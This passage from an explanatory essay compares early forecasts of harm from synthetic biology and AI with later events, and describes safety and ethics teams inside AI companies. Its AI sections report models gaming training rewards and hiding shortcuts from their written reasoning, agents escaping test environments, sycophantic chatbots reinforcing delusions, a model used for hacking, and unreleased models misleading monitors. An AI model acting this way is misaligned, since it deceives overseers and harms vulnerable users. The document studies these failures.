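In March 2010 NSF reported that parts of SynBERC's work on security and risk "appear to be primarily observational in nature" and said a change of leadership would be necessary. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer and the center's strategic director, replaced Rabinow about six months later, according to a *New York Times* article that survives in GMWatch's *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011). A German review of the book, Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst's *Tücken der interdisziplinären Zusammenarbeit*, dates Rabinow's removal to March. He stayed on as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011. Three of his doctoral students also left.

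Rabinow told the newspaper that he had given Keasling practical methods for improving security and preparedness, and that the center had largely ignored them. He accused the scientists of indifference to their "responsibility to larger society". Keasling replied that Rabinow never explained what he wanted to do and never did it. Kevin Costa, the center's administrative director, complained that Rabinow never produced a handbook that scientists or companies could understand. The companies had asked for advice on talking to the public after a disaster. Rabinow answered that his work was not hard to follow and that writing a communication plan was not his responsibility.

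In *Bio-fabrication*, Bennett (2011) describes running a similar project at a related facility, where one director publicly described Bennett's role as keeping the engineers from "slipping into nerd rapture". Bennett came to believe that the biologists expected reassurance from him, in the form of communication, community building and public education. He concedes that Human Practices failed to meet the expectations of its founders, the center and NSF, but calls it "resolutely successful" as an experiment because it revealed the obstacles to collaboration. That is a weak defense of a group whose job included improving security, since almost any failure would count as a success by the same standard.

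Costa's account is the most believable, partly because he blamed both sides. He thought the scientists were looking to Rabinow to lead, while Rabinow was waiting for them to show more enthusiasm. Independent evidence supports each complaint. Even Balmer and Bulpin, two British sociologists who admired the project, warned in a review that the book assumes readers already know the group's many working papers. Bennett's dissertation, which has a chapter subtitled "Deploying Monster-Machine-Mechanism", would probably also have been hard for an engineer to use. As for the scientists, the social scientist Claire Marris quotes a notice for a 2014 SynBERC workshop, which warned that public attitudes "could have a serious dampening effect" on the field. The workshop was meant to train scientists to communicate the field's importance, which is close to the reassurance Bennett described.

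The biologists also had more money and authority. Rabinow and Bennett understood NSF to have required an "equal and integrated" component, but Rabinow received about $723,000 over five years, or 3% of NSF's $23.3 million, not counting Oye's work. Keasling had chosen Rabinow, and the center could replace him.

Oye's half of the division did more conventional policy research and caused less trouble. Mukunda, Oye and Mohr drew on the views of leading synthetic biologists to assess how the technology would affect attack and defense in *What rough beast*. Oye's 2012 case study for the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), *Public Sector Governance of Emerging Risks*, concluded that synthetic biology had received more early risk assessment than other technologies at a similar stage. He was judging a field he took part in, but he also cautioned that its practices might not transfer, because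 unusual pressures had produced them.

Endy and his colleague Megan Palmer shortened the division's name to "Practices". *Synthetic Biology Practices at SynBERC* describes training in safety, security and intellectual property, and ways to get researchers to name their uncertainties about the effects of their work. Palmer and Endy also planned to assess where the programs failed. This work was much closer to what NSF had asked for. The division was also now under one of the center's own leaders, who was less likely than an outsider to ask whether the center should be doing a piece of research at all.

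### What later teams learned

The quarrel made similar work harder elsewhere. Balmer and Bulpin report that synthetic biologists used Rabinow's name as shorthand for their anxieties about working with social scientists.

*Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations*, by Balmer, Calvert and colleagues (2016), draws on more than 48 researcher-years of such work, mostly at British universities. They advise social scientists and biologists to develop new ways of working together, take risks, reflect jointly on how the collaboration is going, discuss the goals they do not share, and be good neighbors who can disagree and still work together.

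Balmer and colleagues' most useful advice is that both sides should commit before the funder awards the grant, and that social scientists should often refuse a last-minute invitation. At SynBERC, NSF added its condition after the scientists had written their proposal, and Rabinow arrived only after the row over Maurer. An early talk about goals might also have revealed that the companies wanted a communication plan and that Rabinow would not write one. Balmer and colleagues generalized from their own experience and did not compare projects that followed their rules with projects that did not, so the rules are plausible but untested.

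They also complain that funders cast social scientists as "foretellers" of bad consequences, a role that encourages speculative ethics. Human Practices did not see prediction as its job, so it is as hard to score on foresight as the Arizona nanotechnology center.

The idea lasted longer among students. iGEM is an international competition in which teams of students engineer organisms, often from standard genetic parts. iGEM's *Human Practices History* (2017) explains that the organizers took the term "human practices" from SynBERC and made such work a condition of a gold medal in 2008. They added a requirement for silver in 2013. Since 2015, iGEM has given separate prizes to teams whose social research changes their own design and to teams that educate or engage the public.

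A medal gives students a reason to take the work seriously, which Rabinow could not give professors. It also tempts them to do whatever satisfies the judges, and iGEM's history offers no evidence that the requirement has made projects safer or more useful. *Self-similarity and synthetic biology* (2024) finds that the effects of such work are hard to demonstrate across the field, since they lie mostly in everyday laboratory habits. Its author has watched scientists and social researchers act surprised when the same problems with collaboration return.

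### Yeast and the wormwood farmers

Keasling's best-known achievement was a yeast that makes artemisinic acid, which a factory can convert into artemisinin, the basis of the leading malaria drugs. Artemisinin usually comes from sweet wormwood, which about 100,000 farmers grew, according to ETC Group's *Artemisinin & Synthetic Biology* (2014). Campaigners warned that the yeast would destroy the market for the crop.

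The threat looked serious for a while. The French drug company Sanofi licensed the yeast in 2008 and had made almost 39 tonnes of the acid by early 2013, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Can GE yeast derived malaria drug survive market obstacles* (2016). It built the capacity to make nearly 60 tonnes of artemisinin a year, about one-third of world demand. That puts demand at about 180 tonnes, or an average of 1.8 kilograms for each of 100,000 growers, so at full capacity the factory could have replaced the output of some 33,000 of them.

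Yet Scientific American's *Synthetic Biology's First Malaria Drug Meets Market Resistance* reports that Sanofi produced no artemisinin from yeast in 2015 and was selling the factory, although the Gates Foundation had supported the technology with $64 million. The main reason was price. Sanofi needed $350 to $400 a kilogram to cover its costs, while artemisinin from plants was selling for less than $250 in early 2016.

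Growers did suffer from unstable prices, but the instability began before Sanofi sold anything. Between 2005 and 2008 the price ranged from about $1,200 to about $120 a kilogram, as shortages led farmers to plant more and the larger harvests then produced a glut. Sanofi may have made a later glut worse. Its goal for 2013 was 35 tonnes, which would have met about a fifth of a year's demand. That could have hurt some farmers, but it was far from enough to ruin them as a group.

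The forecast had therefore not come true by 2016, though a more productive yeast or a long shortage of wormwood could still make it do so. The campaigners and the field's promoters had both wrongly expected the drug to be cheaper to make with yeast than from the plant. At the launch in 2013, Medical Xpress (2013) called the drug synthetic biology's "first triumph" and reported Keasling's hope that it would save lives among the hundreds of millions of people who catch malaria each year.

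Groups outside Human Practices raised the issue first. A Dutch development institute warned about the growers in 2006, and the ETC Group took up the cause soon afterwards. In their 2007 paper, Rabinow and Bennett instead described the major criticism of the project as the danger that overuse of the drug would speed up resistance to it. Resistance did appear, in western Cambodia, but several years before Sanofi sold any drug made with yeast. Rabinow and Bennett also wrote in the paper that artemisinin comes from the bark of a Chinese tree. It comes from sweet wormwood, a leafy annual crop, and the mistake suggests that they had not looked closely at who supplied it.

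### Misuse and the screening of DNA orders

In 2011, Rabinow worried most that someone would make a dangerous organism with DNA from commercial suppliers. Keasling called the idea of a terrorist doing so "kind of far-fetched". The US government took the risk more seriously and had issued guidance on it in 2010.

The usual safeguard is screening, in which a company that makes DNA compares each order with the known sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who became one of SynBERC's investigators, proposed such a system in 2004. In 2006, Maurer tried to get the field to adopt rules. *Synthetic genomics* (Garfinkel, Endy and colleagues, 2007) set out options for governments and companies, so Endy was working on the problem three years before he replaced Rabinow.

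Companies adopted screening before any law required it, but they disagreed about how strict it should be, and two groups of them were soon promoting rival standards. Maurer called this "a race to the bottom" in a *Nature* news item reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and in 2024 it told researchers with federal grants to buy only from companies that screen. An executive order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace those rules, and they missed the deadline. At the end of 2025, no American law required every company to screen.

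Nobody has publicly documented an attack with an organism made by synthetic biology. Some people suspect that a laboratory accident caused the COVID-19 pandemic, but that question is unresolved and mostly concerns research on viruses, not the kind of engineering SynBERC did. It is therefore unclear whether the forecast of misuse was right, since screening may have stopped someone or nobody may have tried. Attempts are probably too rare for a comparison between countries to show which explanation is correct.

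Working scientists saw this danger before the ethics program existed. SynBERC deserves some credit for appointing Maurer, who turned the concern into a proposal, but its leaders then kept the proposal from a vote. Rabinow was right to take the threat seriously, though by 2011 he was repeating a warning others had already begun to act on.

### Mirror bacteria

The most alarming warning about synthetic biology came after SynBERC's funding had ended. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life generally uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognize such a bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. It could then spread with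 little to stop it. They argued that nobody should make one.

Mirror bacteria were still hypothetical in July 2026, according to Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. The title quotes John Glass, a synthetic biologist, who said that nearly everyone in the field agreed. Ireland found that preventing their creation is still harder than that agreement suggests, because individual mirror molecules may make good medicines. A ban on all mirror chemistry could block those medicines, so scientists have to decide how far toward a whole cell the research may go. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, describes scientists pressing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions. In November, Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported that mirror organisms may now be detectable. Detection could give earlier warning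 of a release but would not prevent anyone from building a mirror organism.

This forecast has not been confirmed or refuted, and may never be. If scientists hold back from making mirror bacteria, it could become a self-defeating forecast, with nothing like the ozone simulation to check it against. Testing a mirror bacterium's effects would require making one, which isn't safe, so the case rests on what biologists know about immunity and mirror-image molecules.

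Once again, most of the people who gave the warning were working scientists. An ethics program could have taken up the subject earlier, since *Wired* published an article on the dangers of mirror cells in 2010, while Human Practices was still running. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up. She could act on the warning directly because the project was hers, while Rabinow and Bennett could only advise other people.

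## Early lists of AI harms compared with what happened

AI research had no large public ethics program like the one in genomics. Many early warnings came from reports that AI laboratories and a few charitable funders wrote or paid for, and three of these are old enough to compare with events up to December 2026. The three reports were good at predicting hacking, fraud and models that cheat on their goals, but less good at predicting the harm that chatbots can do to vulnerable users. Fake political videos have so far mattered less than the reports warned.

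### Who wrote the lists

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behavior that nobody intended. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. One had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

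- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (side effects).
- It covers up a mess instead of cleaning it, because its reward depends on seeing no mess (reward hacking).
- It throws away somebody's phone, because people cannot check every decision it makes (scalable oversight).
- It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- It uses its office methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

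These warnings describe precisely what goes wrong inside a system but include little about who would get hurt. Amodei and colleagues left privacy, discrimination, deliberate misuse and economic effects to other researchers.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) set out 19 short scenarios in which AI is used to attack computers, people or politics. It covered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and it excluded mass unemployment. Its 26 authors came from universities, policy institutes, security companies and OpenAI, and the Future of Life Institute paid part of the cost. They cautioned that the scenarios were not definitive forecasts.

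*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) gave the broadest list, describing 21 risks from language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. All 23 authors listed DeepMind, Google's sister company, as an affiliation, so DeepMind presumably paid for most of the work. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, used a later version of the list as its starting point, partly because that version and related papers were among the most cited in the field.

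Weidinger and colleagues labeled each risk "observed" or "anticipated", so their list is unusually easy to score. Language models were already giving false information and bad medical advice in 2021, so naming those problems took no foresight. Outside discrimination and privacy, the list has 14 risks, eight of them labeled "anticipated".

This list includes job losses and the energy that models use in operation, even though a company's researchers might be expected to avoid subjects that embarrass their employer. It mentions the energy used in training only briefly and leaves out the working conditions of the people who label training data.

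### Models that game their goals

In 2016 reward hacking was mostly a curiosity. Amodei and colleagues mentioned an experiment in which software that was supposed to evolve a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer. They predicted that such cases would become more common as AI systems and their surroundings grew more complex.

The early lists were right that AI models would game their training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run with a penalty for taking shortcuts. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which looked like an improvement. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, because the penalty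 had taught the model not to mention them. The paper also reports that Gemini 4 Argon itself tried, in rare cases, to game its grading during training.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) explains this kind of failure through Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for how much bleach it uses may pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues could hardly have predicted exactly how the failure in Google's case would happen, because models did not yet write out their reasoning. But they warned that a capable system might recognize a trap meant to catch it cheating, avoid it and go on doing less obvious harm.

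This counts as a correct prediction, although most of the known damage has been to training runs, test results and software projects. AI agents have also left the test environments that were supposed to contain them.

### Flattery and delusions

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users had. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training signal that limited flattery.

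Amodei and colleagues came close to describing this nine years earlier. They wrote that nobody has time to inspect every job a robot does, so designers will rely on signals that are easier to check, such as "does the user seem happy when they see the office?" A system trained on such a signal may learn to please the user without doing the job well. However, they did not apply the idea to conversation, and they even assumed that systems that only give people recommendations usually have limited potential to cause harm.

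That assumption now looks wrong. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". Many users are vulnerable, whether or not the allegations are true. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, though the estimate does not show how many of them the chatbot had made worse.

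Weidinger and colleagues anticipated part of this. They expected people to trust human-like chatbots too much and to turn to them for psychotherapy, and they invented an example of a chatbot that claims to be a qualified therapist. They also cited a test in which doctors asked a medical chatbot whether an imaginary patient should commit suicide, and it replied, "I think you should." But their example of psychological harm from misplaced trust was "disappointment". They did not describe a chatbot that agrees with a user's false beliefs for weeks until the user loses touch with reality.

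The two laboratory papers therefore covered most elements of the problem, much as ELSI grantees had separately studied police searches and genetic ancestry. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard connected them in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in 2023, two years before the GPT-4o update, when he asked whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. By then researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, had measured language models' tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear.

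### Hacking and fraud

When Brundage and colleagues published their report, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They expected one soon, and cited a survey in which 62% of people at a security conference thought one would happen within a year. They reasoned that attackers had always had to choose between reaching many victims and deceiving a few well. AI would let them deceive many people well by doing the skilled work of researching each target and writing a convincing message.

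The clearest confirmation came more than two years after their five-year horizon ended. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and the hackers broke into a few of them. Weidinger and colleagues were also right about the direction but underestimated the speed, having suggested only that future tools might write simple working code with less and less human help.

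In a 2018 scenario from Brundage and colleagues, criminals use flaws found by AI to infect hundreds of millions of devices and make tens of millions of people pay €300 each. In October 2026, researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Its developers issued emergency fixes on October 21. Five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). In this case, defenders knew about the flaws before attackers did. Brundage and colleagues had expected AI to help both sides and did not claim to know which would win.

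The fraud forecasts were the most accurate. Brundage and colleagues thought chatbots might gain a victim's trust through long exchanges and "perhaps eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. Weidinger and colleagues anticipated scams that imitate a relative's writing style, but excluded video from their study. It is hard to say how much fraud now depends on AI, because victims and police often cannot tell a machine's messages from a person's.

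Weidinger and colleagues also wrote a single sentence about people who pass off a model's writing as their own, "for example, to cheat on an exam". This may be the most common misuse. In a 2025 survey by Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute, 18% of undergraduates said they had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work.

### Fake media

Brundage and colleagues feared propaganda tailored to individual voters and realistic fake videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks. Fake videos of leaders have since appeared, including one in March 2022 that seemed to show Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and he quickly denied it.

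Evidence from elections gives the warning less support. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem*, found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Weidinger and colleagues had already noted that some experts expected human writers to remain the cheaper source of disinformation. Fakes can change votes in ways no one can measure, so we can conclude only that the harm was smaller than feared up to 2024.

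Fake video did far more harm to private people, most of them women and girls, than to politicians. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 fake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic, almost always without the subject's consent. The 2018 fake video scenario by Brundage and colleagues has politicians as its victims, and Weidinger and colleagues did not consider images. Brundage and colleagues' omission of pornography is hard to excuse, because the journalist Samantha Cole had reported on AI-made pornography of actresses in December 2017, two months before they published.

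### Entry-level jobs

Of the three groups, only Weidinger and colleagues treated employment as a risk to study. They expected language models to take over some customer service, translation and programming, but thought widespread unemployment was unlikely in the short to medium term. They worried more that a few of the new jobs would be well paid and many would be dull, such as checking a model's output for errors.

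The damage so far seems to be falling on people trying to start a career. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to compare occupations. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other jobs, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier trend predicted. Most of the gap comes from companies not hiring people rather than laying them off.

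The report names AI only as a possible cause. High interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic are plausible alternatives. If AI caused much of the gap, the forecast was partly right. Weidinger and colleagues named the occupations but did not foresee that employers would keep their experienced staff and stop recruiting beginners.

### The scores

| Harm | Named by | Verdict | Reason, where disputed |
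|---|---|---|---|
| Models gaming their goals | Amodei and colleagues | Hit | Most known damage is in training, testing and software |
| AI-assisted hacking | Brundage and colleagues; Weidinger and colleagues | Hit | The clearest case came after the five-year horizon |
| Fraud by impersonation | Brundage and colleagues; Weidinger and colleagues | Hit | |
| Flattery | Amodei and colleagues | Partial hit | They described the mechanism, but not in chatbots |
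| Reinforced delusions | Weidinger and colleagues | Partial hit | They named excessive trust but not delusions; the lawsuits are allegations |
| Fewer entry-level jobs | Weidinger and colleagues | Partial hit | AI's share of the decline is uncertain |
| Fake media deciding elections | Brundage and colleagues | False alarm up to 2024 | Small effects are hard to detect |
| Terrorist robots that pick out their victims | Brundage and colleagues | False alarm up to 2023 | Armed drones have advanced quickly since |
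| Sexual images of private people | Nobody | Miss | A lenient reader could credit the general warning about fake video |

Of the eight risks that DeepMind's list called "anticipated", the predictions about fraud and malicious code were correct. Those about excessive trust in chatbots, damage to jobs, and harm to writers and artists were partly correct. The last was only partly correct because Weidinger and colleagues expected models to produce substitutes for human work without breaking copyright law, whereas the largest settlement so far, $1.5 billion from Anthropic in 2025, concerned pirated books that the company had downloaded. Disinformation has done less harm than they feared. There is too little public evidence to judge their warnings about surveillance and about chatbots that coax private information out of users. This gives a rough success rate of 63% (five of eight) if partly correct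 predictions are included and 25% (two of eight) if they are not. Both figures count the two undecided risks as failures.

### The release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing prose. It said it would not release the full model because it feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published a small version and then larger ones in May and August. In November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

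Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2, perhaps for publicity. Later events support their view of this model. Two graduate students published their own version in August, and anyone could download OpenAI's after November, but no wave of abuse followed. Holding the model back therefore cannot explain why so little went wrong.

OpenAI's defenders can reply that nobody knew this in February 2019, and that the delay lasted only nine months. Outside researchers used the time to study how persuasive the text was and how well software could detect it. The capability also carried some risk. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which GPT-2 wrote false reports of computer security threats that expert analysts believed. In 2020 a student used its successor, GPT-3, to write a blog post that reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology site, and few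 readers noticed that a machine had written it.

This argument defends the decision well but the forecast less well. OpenAI was right that language models would soon write convincing falsehoods, but it was wrong about which model would make them a problem. People may also be less likely to listen to a company's next warning if an earlier one came too soon.

### What researchers foresaw about their own work

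In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, tried to make foresight the job of all its authors by requiring every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Their average length was 169 words. About 10% of authors effectively declined to write one, which the rules allowed if they thought the question did not apply. In theoretical work the share was 25%. On average, each statement contained 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without using any such word.

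*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) took a random sample of 300 statements and sorted the effects mentioned in them into themes.

| Theme | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
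| Media, including fake news | 6% |

Efficiency, the most common theme, is mostly a technical virtue. Bias and privacy were already familiar concerns in 2020. Jobs and fake media came up much less often, and none of the 11 themes concerns people who become attached to a chatbot or trust it too much. Only about 10% of the statements mentioned when the effects might arrive, usually only as "immediate" or "long-term". Some authors listed benefits and then added a sentence about possible misuse, in one case that any method of its kind might have military uses.

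Scoring these statements as forecasts for AI as a whole would be unfair. Each author was writing about one paper, and someone who has proved a theorem about optimization cannot be expected to predict lawsuits over chatbots. In a survey of 50 researchers, the great majority had also spent less than two hours on their statement. NeurIPS announced the requirement when much of the research was nearly finished, so it was usually too late to change the project.

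The longest statement, 4,337 words in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, shows what more effort could achieve. It named phishing, disinformation and fraudulent student essays two years before ChatGPT appeared. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on misuse, fairness and social effects. They also had the advantage of studying a model with obvious uses, but most other researchers had neither the time nor a colleague whose job was to look for harm.

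NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021 and replaced it with a checklist on which authors report whether they have discussed negative effects. That discussion now counts toward the page limit, which leaves less room for the science. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether the statements had changed anyone's research, and one year of statements was probably not enough to show it.

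### Did naming a harm prevent it?

Some warnings clearly led to action. Brundage and colleagues recommended that researchers assess a model's risks before publishing it, and consider releasing some work only to selected people. OpenAI, where several of them worked, did much the same with GPT-2 a year later. Companies also look for hackers among their own customers, which is how Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign. It closed the accounts and warned the victims, but some of the attacks had already succeeded.

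Warnings about fake political videos may have reduced the harm a little by prompting many companies to forbid users to impersonate candidates. But these precautions cannot be the main reason the videos had only a modest effect, because by 2024 anyone could download image and voice models without such restrictions.

The early warning about reward hacking mainly gave researchers a name for the problem and experiments to try. It did not stop the problem from spreading to the most advanced models. Google now avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, and gives the accidental training run as an example of why. OpenAI researchers had reported the same effect in March 2025, before Google published its own case.

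Flattery is the most discouraging example, because OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior already ruled it out. Before the company launched its GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. In 2019, when it had no product to sell, OpenAI had delayed GPT-2 over a much more speculative danger.

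## Ethics and safety budgets inside AI companies

AI companies employ their own ethics and safety researchers, who can often find a problem in a model before the public does. Their employers can also overrule them, reassign them or close their teams. OpenAI broke up one such team less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company then had. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators far more access than outsiders used to have, but the companies still control how much of the evidence the evaluators can publish.

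### Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru

In autumn 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with several colleagues, some of them at the University of Washington. The paper warned that training large language models uses a great deal of energy, that the models absorb prejudices from text on the web, and that readers may mistake their fluent prose for understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She replied that she would take her name off if Google met certain conditions, such as telling her who had objected, and that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. In December Google wrote that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says the company fired her.

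Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had reached internal reviewers only a day before its deadline and overlooked recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google often approved papers at short notice, and more than 2,000 employees signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, who had been searching her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential documents out of its systems.

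Dean's complaint about missing research may have been fair, but authors can usually fix that by adding a few references. A conference published the paper in March 2021, so scholarly quality seems unlikely to have been Google's only concern. Money was not the issue either, since Google said a few months later that it would double its AI ethics research staff to 200. A guaranteed budget would not have protected the paper, because its authors still needed their employer's permission to publish, whereas scholars with ELSI grants did not need NIH's.

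### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's general AI principles. It had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganization in October 2022 cut it to seven, and Microsoft closed the team in early 2023 while laying off 10,000 people across the company. At a meeting about the reorganization, John Montgomery, a vice president, said that the pressure from senior executives to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was "very, very high", according to a recording that the newsletter *Platformer* obtained.

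Microsoft replied that it had kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and had added people to do similar work in product teams. In 2024 it said more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, up from 350. A former member of the closed team told *Platformer* that product staff often could not see how the principles applied to their own work, and that the team's job had been to show them. Both accounts may be true, because a company can employ more people on responsible AI while losing those most useful to designers.

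The team had also warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could imitate living artists closely enough to cost them income. It suggested blocking the artists' names, but it could only advise. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool without blocking the names, while Microsoft said it had made changes in response to the memo. The team described who would be harmed, how it would happen and what to do about it, which is much more than the genome program's 1989 list did for most of its entries.

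### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

OpenAI promised the team a share of the computing capacity it had already secured, so the amount was fixed and became a smaller part of the total as the company bought more. OpenAI later said that its capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. If the 2023 figure is roughly what it had secured when it made the promise, the team's share would have been about 0.04 gigawatts, or about 7% of capacity in 2024 and 2% in 2025. The true percentages could be higher, because the promise may also have covered capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.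 The genome program's legal minimum was 5% of each year's budget, so it rose with the budget.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share and the company repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". The company said spreading the team's members among its other research groups would help it meet its safety goals.

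Spreading safety researchers across a company can be useful, much as Congress wanted social research built into nanotechnology laboratories. A safety researcher who sits with the people training a model may hear about a problem sooner. But the promise of computing power had no yearly schedule or public accounts, so outsiders could not check it even while the team existed. Once the team was gone, nobody inside the company was in a position to claim the computing power.

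### Later reorganizations and three firings

Meta also broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to groups that build generative AI products. In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, had also led the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. He left partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team of six or seven people and called this a routine reorganization.

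A more bitter dispute followed in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Forlini reports that they had helped investigate a recent attack in which OpenAI's own AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI accused the three of a "significant breach of trust" and of breaking its rules on sensitive information. They replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*, 2026). In an open letter, they wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). OpenAI denied that it had fired them for raising safety concerns.

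Outsiders cannot judge who is right without seeing what OpenAI's investigation found. But even if the firings were justified, they could discourage other staff from talking to outside evaluators, because people who are unsure what they may say will probably say less.

### The power to delay a release

At OpenAI, a Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit foundation's board can delay a model until the company has dealt with the committee's concerns. Delaware's attorney general secured that power in the agreement that let OpenAI restructure in 2025, so the company cannot simply drop it. The genome program's working group never had comparable authority.

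Other safeguards are easier to withdraw, and each company can cite its competitors as a reason to be less strict. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it did not have adequate protections ready. It gave up that promise in February 2026, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. OpenAI's 2025 safety rules allow it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protections.

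By late 2026, many employees doubted that the strongest models should be released at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these unreleased models had been difficult or perhaps impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

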